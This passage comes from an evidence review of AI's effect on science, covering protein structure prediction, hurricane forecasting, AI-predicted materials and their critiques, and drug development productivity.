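In one of those papers, Andrea Pauli's laboratory investigated how Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that it joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that fits Bouncer, and experiments confirmed this.

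The percentages show a change in the direction of research, but not that the total amount grew. If each group had 100 papers a year and scientists then wrote ten fewer on the first and ten more on the second, the second would gain 22% relative to the first while the total stayed at 200. The two groups did have roughly similar numbers of papers overall, because proteins with known structures were few but had 9 to 18 times as many papers each.

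Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a given protein, and saw no significant increase for proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep much of this work private. A lack of possible targets probably doesn't explain the result. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers first have to learn what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease. If so, predicting structures removed only one of several obstacles to early drug research.

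A report by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, describes AlphaFold 2's effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed". The report covers 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and structures, and compares work linked to AlphaFold 2 with ordinary structural biology and with other advanced methods. Google DeepMind (2025), which supported the study, highlights that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. Work linked to the tool was also twice as likely as typical structural biology to be cited in clinical articles, and more likely to be cited in patents.

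The 40% increase among users and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be right. Other research that Hill and Stein cite found that highly productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, so some of the difference between users and non-users may come from who the users are. Hill and Stein's comparison is less exposed to this problem because it depends on which proteins already had structures, not on which scientists chose the tool. On the evidence so far, AlphaFold has changed what biologists study and made some experiments easier, but it has not measurably increased the number of structures they solve or the amount of published early drug research.

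### After 2020

For single proteins, scores improved slightly in 2022 and almost not at all in 2024. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) say this is mainly because most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. Scores this close to the maximum can no longer show whether prediction methods are improving.

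Progress on protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, is more informative because predictions there had more room to improve. Deep learning produced a huge gain in 2022, but there was little further progress in 2024, and some of the apparent improvement may have come from easier targets. The record so far looks like a jump in accuracy for single proteins, another for complexes two years later, and then a pause. The organisers' page for the 2026 contest, CASP (2026), describes a "performance plateau".

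Several related problems remain hard:

- **RNA.** Without a similar known structure to copy, almost all predictions in 2024 were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. The likeliest reason is a shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures that year.
- **Antibodies attached to their targets.** The two partners did not evolve together over long periods, so the usual evolutionary clue is missing. The best team in 2024 still scored poorly on three of eight targets.
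- **Proteins that change shape.** Of ten targets with several distinct shapes, only one yielded an accurate prediction of a shape not seen before.
- **How tightly a drug binds.** The best ranking of candidate molecules had a correlation of just 0.42 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect. Giving teams the experimental structures did not help.

The last result may help explain the weak effect on drug research, because even with a perfect structure, the teams could not determine which molecule would bind best.

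More data can help with some of these problems. Five drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins with molecules attached. Its share of highly accurate predictions on a test set of 1,056 rose from about a third to more than half, according to the business site Inc. Russia. The method stayed the same, which suggests that scarce data had held the model back more than any limit of deep learning had.

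Newer systems can also design proteins. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, used its model ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology, and the designs worked in the laboratory. Designing a new protein is closer to invention than predicting the shape of an existing one. But this was a weaker test than a CASP round, because there were only five targets and Biohub chose them itself.

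Mao and Yang (2026), of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several categories of the 2026 contest, including single proteins and immune complexes, by running several prediction engines and selecting the best result. These wins do not settle whether the plateau has ended, because a ranking compares teams with each other and does not measure progress across the whole field.

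AlphaFold's success is also weak evidence that AI can invent things in general. It does one task, and people had already chosen the problem, agreed on how to score predictions and spent decades collecting solved structures. General-purpose AI agents are only beginning to attempt structure prediction. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested coding agents on predicting structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply when they couldn't, and they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

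## Weather and hurricane forecasting

Weather forecasting, unlike protein structure prediction, was improving steadily before AI arrived, so any gain from AI has to stand out against that trend. The record is also easy to trust, because forecasters publish predictions in advance and anyone can compare them with the actual weather, which makes every live forecast as blind a test as a CASP round.

### How forecasters keep score

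The US National Hurricane Center in Miami scores its forecasts of hurricanes and weaker tropical storms mainly on track error and intensity error. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual peak wind speeds, in knots.

Some storms are much easier to predict than others, so the centre also calculates skill:

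skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline comes from a simple statistical model that uses a storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no data on the state of the atmosphere. *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average official three-day track error of 85 miles in the Atlantic in 2025, compared with 294 miles for the baseline, which is a skill of 71%.

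One common way to measure the accuracy of everyday weather forecasts is to compare predicted and actual departures from the seasonal norm and count how many days ahead the two still agree closely. By measures like this, forecasts have improved by about one day each decade, so a six-day forecast became roughly as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

### The trend for storm tracks

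Hurricane tracks have their own history. These are the average official errors in the Atlantic, in nautical miles, from the National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors*:

| Period | One day ahead | Two days | Three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 88 | 164 | 246 |
| 2000s | 61 | 113 | 167 |
| 2010s | 41 | 70 | 103 |
| 2020–24 | 34 | 59 | 90 |

Three-day forecasts in the 2000s were about as accurate as two-day forecasts in the 1990s, and three-day forecasts in the 2010s were slightly better than two-day forecasts in the 2000s. This gain of about a day per decade is the same as for general weather. Progress has been slower in the latest figures. By interpolation, a three-day forecast in 2020–24 was as accurate as a 62-hour forecast in the 2010s, a gain of ten hours in about seven and a half years, or 13 hours per decade.

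Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, attribute the long improvement in track forecasts to more realistic global models, far more satellite data, better ways of feeding that data into the models, and averaging several models. They noticed that progress had slowed or stopped between 2012 and 2016. Small errors in a forecast grow until they overwhelm it, and by one estimate track errors double every 40 hours. At that rate, the 12-hour error of those years, about 25 miles, would grow to roughly 71 miles at three days, which would be the lowest error possible. Landsea and Cangialosi thought forecasters might reach that limit within five seasons if errors fell at the earlier rate.

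*On the limits of tropical cyclone track prediction*, from NOAA's Global Systems Laboratory, describes a 2020 reply in which Feifan Zhou and Zoltan Toth re-examined the same data. The next few seasons also cast doubt on a plateau. In 2024, the last season before AI models entered the centre's operations, official track forecasts set accuracy records at every range (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season*). The three-day error was 67 miles that year and 111 miles the year before, so a single season is weak evidence of the trend.

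### Learning the weather from its history

A physics-based model, which needs a supercomputer, divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes, then repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. During training, the network takes a past state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. To make a forecast, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models contain no physics and instead find patterns in historical records that are too subtle for a person to extract.

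Learned weather models still depend on physics-based models. Nobody measured the whole atmosphere every few hours in 1985, so the archives used for training are reconstructions, in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between old observations. Each new forecast usually starts from a similar blend of fresh observations and a physics-based model. Learned models therefore still need data from satellites, weather balloons and aircraft.

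The first competitive systems appeared between 2022 and 2024. Nvidia's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather came out in 2022. Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed at the end of that year and beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. In 2024, GenCast produced a range of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

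Google DeepMind trained its current hurricane model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of almost 5,000 storms, according to its *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August. The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. This speed makes it practical to run 1,000 versions of each forecast, up from 50 in 2025, and see how often a rare outcome occurs.

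### Is it really an extra day?

On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of both track and intensity were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind equates this with about a decade of progress, which is right if forecasts had been gaining a day of lead time per decade. At the slower recent pace of official track forecasts, the same gain would take about 18 years. All the models were forecasting the same storms, so there is no gap in years between the forecasts to subtract from these figures.

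A test on past storms is weaker evidence than a live season, and the 2025 season provided one. Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts of the same storms made at the same times, with these average track errors in nautical miles:

| | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's model | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
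| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA, a weighted blend of models | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| Number of forecasts | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

The extra day does appear in the Atlantic, where DeepMind's three-day error of 66.5 miles was close to the two-day error of 65.2 miles for ECMWF's model. But by day five the two models had about the same error. Part of the three-day gap also comes from averaging, since DeepMind's entry is the mean of many runs and ECMWF's is a single run. Averaging reduces error even without AI. The mean of the main US model's runs had a three-day error of 100 miles, compared with 129 for its single run. DeepMind's error was still a third lower than that of the US mean.

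The gain over the official forecasts the public already received is smaller, because human forecasters at the hurricane centre had long been blending models and correcting for their faults. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day storm-track forecast was as good as an official forecast made about 63 hours ahead, a gain of nine hours, compared with 24 over a single model. Nine hours equals perhaps four years of progress at the old rate of a day per decade, or seven at the recent pace, while the gain over a single model equals roughly 10 to 18 years. In the eastern Pacific, the gain over the official three-day forecast was about 15 hours. These estimates don't apply to everyday weather, where the claim of a 20% improvement on selected measures is different and less precise.

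John Cangialosi, Jonathan Martinez and James Franklin, who produced the official verification or later comparisons, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper, so these evaluations are not wholly independent. This matters less than it would in most fields, because the score is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, and the hurricane centre publishes its data.

### A step or a faster pace?

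A single AI model that isn't updated can lower forecast error once, but it can't make forecasts improve faster from year to year. DeepMind's chart shows that its model's three-day error in predicting a storm's track stayed at around 100 km (54 nautical miles) from 2023 to 2025, well below ECMWF's but not falling. For AI to speed up the rate of improvement, each new version would have to widen the lead over ECMWF.

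The 2026 season seems at first to show this. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), television hurricane specialist Michael Lowry used Franklin's figures up to 6 September to report that DeepMind's track forecasts were beating the official ones by as much as 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In the 2025 table, the lead for the two regions combined was only 6%.

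Most of that difference may come from where the storms were. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, left the Atlantic with 10 named storms and one hurricane in 2026, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*. DeepMind's five-day lead in the eastern Pacific alone was already 22% in 2025. A rise from 22% to about 30% between two seasons with different storms is too small to establish a trend.

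Official forecasts from 2025, the first year forecasters had these models, are also mixed evidence that AI improved accuracy. In the Atlantic, the three-day error rose from 67 miles to 85, though it was 5% below the 2020–24 average. In the eastern Pacific, where progress had levelled off, official forecasts set accuracy records at every range from one to five days. The storms there were somewhat easier to forecast than usual, but skill at three days still rose from an average of 68.5% to 75.6%. From 60 hours onwards, the official forecasts also beat all the established blends of models, and only DeepMind's model did better. This is consistent with forecasters using DeepMind's model, but they may just have had a very good year.

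From 2026, comparisons between DeepMind's forecasts and the official ones are harder to interpret because the National Hurricane Center has begun using DeepMind's model. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the model now feeds into some of the centre's own blends. As official forecasts use more AI, DeepMind's lead over them should shrink even if its model keeps improving, and the official record will become the better measure of AI's effect. The centre uses five-year averages because annual errors vary so much with the paths storms take, and the first such average with AI models available throughout will cover 2026 to 2030.

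The evidence so far fits a one-time improvement, but there are too few seasons of data to rule out a faster pace of improvement. Forecasts may still improve further. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, DeepMind's track error was 18 miles at 12 hours. If that error had doubled every 40 hours, as the proposed floor on error assumes, it would have reached 52 miles at three days. The actual error was 45 miles, so the floor is not firm, at least in a season when storms were easy to forecast.

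### Storm strength and other weak points

Hurricane intensity was harder to forecast than track long before AI. Average three-day intensity errors in the Atlantic fell by about 40%, from about 19 knots in the 1990s to 11 in 2020–24, while track errors fell by more than 60%. The currents that steer a storm are hundreds of miles wide, but its strength depends on processes near its core that a coarse global model misses. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes progress in intensity forecasting over the past 15 years as slow and often stagnant.

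DeepMind's model matched the official three-day intensity error of 14.6 knots in the Atlantic in 2025. In the eastern Pacific it was clearly worse, with an error of 12.9 knots against the official 10.5, and at four and five days one of the hurricane centre's specialised physics-based models was much more accurate. In the first part of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official intensity forecasts, but the HCCA blend of models did better.

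ECMWF's learned model showed promise in forecasting hurricane tracks in 2025 but had essentially negative skill on intensity, meaning that a simple statistical baseline was more accurate. Cangialosi and colleagues found little or no intensity skill in ECMWF's physics-based model either. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes the learned model's poor intensity forecasts to a grid too coarse to capture the storm's core and a training method that smooths out the strongest winds. The method trains the model to keep its average error low, so if a storm could be in either of two places, the model does best by forecasting a weak storm spread across both.

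The grid can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's model forecasts intensity well at almost the same resolution, 28 km. Its developers say they do not fully understand why it does so well, though they trained it on storm records as well as on the atmosphere and had it generate many distinct outcomes. ECMWF's remedy is a second learned model that predicts the first one's errors. Local 10 reports that it cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. So far, it corrects only the single forecast, not the sets of many runs that forecasters prefer. AI models vary widely in quality, as Lowry (2026) points out in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

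Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is the most dangerous case. It is also a natural worry for AI models, because they learn from past storms and few of those were extreme. DeepMind points to Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The company says its model predicted both the rapid strengthening and the landfall, and helped the hurricane centre warn people early. The case is impressive, but one storm cannot establish a success rate. Even a whole season is a small sample. The 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts in the 2025 comparison came from a handful of storms and were made as little as six hours apart, so many of them shared the same mistakes.

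The models' forecasts can also be inconsistent. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest average track error, but they swung back and forth from one run to the next, while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. Average error does not measure how much a forecast shifts between runs, which matters to anyone deciding whether to evacuate an island.

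## New materials

Unlike protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, materials science has no agreed score, so people often judge its progress by counting new materials. In 2023 and 2024, such counts made it look as if AI had already transformed the field, but they shrank or collapsed when other researchers examined them.

### From prediction to product

Most of this work concerns inorganic crystals, such as the compounds in batteries, magnets and computer chips. A researcher first predicts that certain elements will form a stable crystal. Somebody then has to make it, usually by mixing and heating powders, prove that the result is the intended crystal, and measure its properties. Few crystals perform well enough and are cheap enough to be used in a product.

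At the first stage, a crystal counts as "stable" if no mixture of competing compounds containing the same elements has a lower energy, so it should not break down into them. A computer estimates these energies with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics. The calculation assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and does not show how to make it.

Finding a recipe for making a new material can take weeks or months of experiments. Technology Networks' *AI Model Guides Scientists Through the Synthesis of Complex Materials* describes this as often the slowest step in developing a usable material. Atoms move slowly through solids, so heated powders often turn into a mixture of unwanted compounds.

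Suppose a laboratory can try to make 100 predicted crystals a year, succeeds with 20, and finds one useful. If AI raises the number of predictions from 1,000 to 100,000, the laboratory can still try only 100 a year. It will find more useful materials only if AI also picks better candidates or speeds up making and testing them.

### GNoME's 384,870 crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy much faster than a full calculation. Its developers used it to screen candidates, ran the full calculation on the promising ones, and trained the network further on the results. They reported 2.2 million new crystals that were stable when compared with everything previously known. When the new crystals were also compared with one another, 384,870 still counted as stable.

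According to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), experiments before GNoME had found about 20,000 crystals that count as stable by this kind of calculation, and earlier computer searches had raised the total to 48,000. The paper calls its result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". If experimenters took about a century to find their 20,000, they would need more than 1,900 years at that rate to find as many as are on the new list, though the list consists of predictions and people had actually made the 20,000.

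In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether GNoME's predictions were credible, novel and useful. They picked ten entries at random and, for each one, found a known crystal with essentially the same structure. In most cases, GNoME's version differed only in giving similar elements separate positions.

One of the predicted compounds, for example, contains the metals terbium and samarium, whose atoms have the same charge and almost the same size. GNoME put them in different places in the crystal. But at the temperatures at which chemists make such compounds, the two metals would almost certainly mix at random over those places, an effect not included in a calculation at absolute zero. With the metals mixed, the compound has a structure that chemists have known since 1960.

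Ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the list had entirely new structures, a random ten would still miss them all about 6% of the time. But the same fault shows up in the whole list. Artificial order makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common types of symmetry on GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they cover about 34% of the list. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of known crystals.

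The usefulness of the compounds was also in doubt. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements. Thousands are compounds of actinium, an element so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Cheetham and Seshadri call a compound a material only once it has shown some function, and by that standard GNoME had proposed compounds but produced no new materials. They still thought the approach was sound and expected some of the entries to be truly new. A new combination of elements in a familiar structure also counts as a new compound, if somebody can make it.

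Outside checking was the attribution test that caught the problem, and it took about five months. Asking for the total number of candidates would not have helped, because GNoME's developers had published the whole list.

### The A-Lab

Researchers can address doubts about predicted crystals by trying to make them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* alongside the GNoME paper, describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that does this. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposes ingredients and a temperature. Robotic arms mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and carry the product to an X-ray machine. Other models use the X-ray pattern to identify what has formed. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the software plans another recipe based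 on the reactions already recorded.

The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. Its developers originally reported 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the A-Lab's published X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The main problem was again disorder. When two elements take separate positions in a crystal, the X-ray pattern often has extra peaks. One target, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample lacked that peak, and its pattern matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years.

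Of the 36 products the A-Lab classed as full successes, 24 showed no evidence of the predicted atomic order. For 18, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly, and three were already in the main database of known crystals. Only one had none of the errors Leeman and colleagues looked for. Five were related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used, and chemists had described the disordered versions in the 1980s.

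Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published charts, so their fits were rougher than the original data would have allowed. But the novelty check did not depend on those fits alone. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, which compares crystals by their geometry, reports that a computer found close matches in the database within seconds for all 43 of the A-Lab's full and partial successes. A close match doesn't prove that two compounds are the same, but it shows which claims should be checked again.

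The A-Lab team replied in a 2026 correction, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*. They had reanalysed the original patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. They stood by 36 compounds, classed four as inconclusive, and dropped one that had been in the training data by mistake. That makes 36 out of 57, or 63%. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The word "inorganic" has replaced "novel" in the paper's title.

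The disagreement is partly about definitions. The A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues regard it as a different substance, and usually one that was already known. They also still disagree about how well some of the proposed structures fit the data. The corrected paper is evidence that a robot can plan and carry out syntheses with little help, which is a real achievement, but it is no longer evidence of dozens of discoveries.

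Checking by outside researchers was again the most important test. The A-Lab did better than most projects at disclosing its total attempts, because it reported every target it missed and why. At its rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one A-Lab would need more than 300 years to attempt all 384,870 crystals on GNoME's list.

### The study of 1,018 scientists

Neither project could show whether AI leads to more products. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a paper from late 2024, seemed to do so. It described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company that had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed recipes for new materials. Teams received the tool in three waves, in random order, starting in May 2022, so those still waiting served as a comparison group.

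The reported gains were 44% in materials discovered, 39% in patent filings and 17% in product prototypes. Research efficiency rose by 13 to 15% with the tool's cost included. The output of the best tenth of scientists rose by 81%, while the bottom third gained little, apparently because they were worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

A doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the paper, and two of the university's leading economists praised it. One was Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast of AI's economic effect had left out changes to science. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service cited the paper, as did *The Economist*, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Few other studies reported a measurement of AI's effect on invention inside a company.

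On 16 May 2025, MIT disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had reported their doubts to the university, and they said that nobody should rely on the findings. Privacy rules kept MIT from publishing the outcome of its review.

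That November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the whole study appeared to be made up. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but the agreement to use them was fake. Outsiders had suspected that the unnamed firm was Corning or 3M, but both companies told the newspaper that they had not run the experiment or shared data.

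The study appeared to pass nearly every attribution test. The timing fitted, the comparison group was random, the costs were included, and the materials seemed to lead to patents and prototypes. But these tests all depend on the data being genuine. Only an outside check of the data's source, such as a call to the company, would have caught the problem.

A materials scientist might also have noticed that something was wrong with the paper. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's post on the blog BS Detector, points out that hardly any company employs a thousand people to discover materials, and that the paper measured novelty on a single scale for substances as different as metals and polymers. The paper's results were also suspiciously clean. The post was written with hindsight, but the chemist Robert Palgrave, one of the A-Lab's critics, doubted the paper when it first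 came out, mainly because it is so hard to define what counts as a "new" material.

The withdrawn study's most famous figure, that researchers with AI discover 44% more materials, still appears in print. A January 2026 trade magazine article, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), repeated it but credited a market-intelligence firm and did not mention the study.

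### What laboratories have made since

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida published *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, a direct test of predicted crystals. They chose 34 three-element compounds that large public databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and used X-rays to see what had formed.

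| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted structure, new compound | 3 |
| Predicted structure, but the compound or a close relative was already known | 3 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| Elements mixed over the same positions | 11 |
| Separated into other compounds | 11 |
| Not the predicted structure, and not identified | 4 |

By the strict standard that Leeman and colleagues had argued for, 3 of the 34 predictions (9%) succeeded. The group used only one method, so some of the failed materials might form under other conditions. The databases consist largely of conventional calculations, so the result is a test of computer prediction in general more than of AI.

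Better screening could avoid some of the failures. A separate model estimates from a compound's formula how likely its elements are to mix. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that turned out to be disordered versions of the prediction, and about 20% for each of the three new compounds. It was much less useful for the 11 that separated into other compounds, giving nine of them a probability of 20% or lower.

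Success rates elsewhere vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a chemical family that chemists understood well, and another that made none of 15 in less familiar chemistry. A third made 7 of 16, but six of those were already known. A success rate for predicted crystals therefore means little unless readers know which chemistry it came from.

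AI has also begun to help researchers make new materials. Researchers at MIT trained a model called DiffSyn on more than 23,000 published recipes and used its suggestions to produce a new zeolite, a porous crystal used in industrial chemistry, that withstood heat better. *The Precursor Genome* describes 1,035 reactions between pairs of ingredients that the A-Lab ran, recording the conditions and products of each. Such a collection could matter more than another list of predictions. AlphaFold learned from an archive of verified protein structures, but Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that materials science has too little data for AI to succeed without substantial chemical knowledge.

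Automated laboratories now search for new recipes as well as repeating known ones. One called Rainbow carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals to find the best ones for six target colours, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). In June 2026, North Carolina State University announced in *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* that its system had searched hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions. The company Radical AI can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. That rate is impressive, but like the other counts, it measures an intermediate step in developing a new material.

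A team led from Linköping University in Sweden trained an AI system to recognise the structure of MXenes, layered materials a few atoms thick that might be useful for storing energy or purifying water. The system found 33 candidates that other chemists had already made without recognising them as possible MXenes. The team then made seven layered MXenes and 11 new ones containing rare-earth elements, as Wataru Nakamura (2026) reports for WirelessWire News. Unlike most of GNoME's crystals, these materials have been made, but nobody yet knows whether they will perform well enough, or be easy enough to make in bulk, for a product.

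General-purpose AI models have had less success in materials science than in mathematics. In November 2026 the start-up Discovered Materials offered $1 million in prizes for solving five open problems that academics had helped it choose. *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* (Fernholz, 2026) reports that the company first gave leading models several days on each problem, and they made little progress. Advaith Sridhar, one of the company's founders, said materials problems are harder to state precisely than mathematical ones, which often have a yes-or-no answer.

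Performance records would be stronger evidence than any of these counts. Examples include the highest temperature at which a superconductor works, the energy a battery can store, and the strength of a permanent magnet. The superconductor record jumped sharply in 1987 without AI. An AI-designed material that beat one of these records by a wide margin would be hard to dismiss if an outside laboratory had made and measured it. The new zeolite, catalysts and MXenes are a different kind of result, and they leave open whether AI has made any long-run record improve faster than its past trend.

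Predicting more compounds may not improve these records. Cheetham and Seshadri found that most breakthroughs in materials, including high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring known compounds. If so, AI might contribute more by finding new uses for known compounds, as the MXene team hopes to do, than by predicting hundreds of thousands of new ones. Sridhar expects his company to find an industrially useful material within a year, a forecast others can check by the end of 2027.

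## Drug development

Unlike materials science, drug development has a long-running measure of performance, the number of new medicines per dollar of research, which fell for sixty years. Many people hope that AI will reverse the decline, but drugs are approved years after the discoveries behind them, so most of the evidence about AI comes from earlier stages of development.

### Eroom's law

The number of new drugs produced per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, falling about a hundredfold in total. In 2012 J. W. Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with the rapid improvement in computer chips over the same period. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, but research spending per drug grew.

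Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, attributes much of the decline to the success of older drugs. When a patent expires, generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the original price, so any new drug for the same disease has to beat one that is both good and cheap. Generics have grown from a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. Companies have moved their research to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where earlier methods failed. On this account, ideas for new blood pressure drugs are no longer worth much, though they may be no harder to find than before.

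Researchers have also lost some of their most productive methods. In the 1950s and 1960s they experimented on patients in ways that would now horrify people. Today they rely more on animals, cell cultures and computer simulations as models of patients. Tests on infected animals were a good guide to which antibiotics would work in people, but those antibiotics are now cheap generics, so the model has little commercial use. Most of the diseases that still need treatments have poor models.

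Scannell argues that the quality of a model usually matters more than the number of candidates it can test. If one candidate in 100 would help patients, and a weak model passes 60% of the good candidates and 40% of the bad ones, only 1.5% of those that pass are good. Testing a thousand times as many candidates would let more through, but the share of good ones would stay the same. A model that passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones raises that share to 8%.

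This may explain why earlier technology did not help more. Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies adopted DNA sequencing, automated screening and computational chemistry, and some of these tools became thousands of times cheaper. The cost of each new drug still rose. The same could happen with AI if it mainly supplies more drug candidates.

The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, while spending has risen much less. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* reports a 25.8% increase for the US industry between 2008 and 2019, after inflation. These figures suggest that output per dollar rose by something like 60% in a period when Eroom's law would have more than halved it. This is a rough estimate because the periods don't match exactly, and the gain is small compared with the earlier hundredfold fall. Each new drug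 also has fewer eligible patients than before, partly because companies now work more on rare diseases. Many of those diseases have a simple genetic cause, which makes them easier to model well.

AI cannot have caused this upturn, because hardly any AI-derived drugs had entered trials before 2015. If approvals per dollar keep rising slowly in the late 2020s, that alone would not be evidence of AI's effect, because it would continue a trend that began without AI.

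### From target to approval

A drug programme usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity researchers want to change. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. In phase I, doctors give the drug to a small group of people, mainly to check its safety and see how the body handles it. Phase II is the first real test of whether it helps patients, and phase III repeats that test on a larger scale. The company then applies for approval.

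Developing a drug takes about 10 to 15 years, and only about 10% of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review. Cancer drugs are harder to develop. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three clinical phases alone, and a less than 5% chance of getting through them.

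Given these figures, faster discovery can shorten drug development only so much. Suppose discovery takes 4 years of a 12-year programme and AI makes it ten times faster. Discovery then takes 0.4 years and the other stages still take 8, so the whole programme takes 8.4 years, 30% less than before. Even instant discovery would save only 4 years, the same as halving the time the other stages take.

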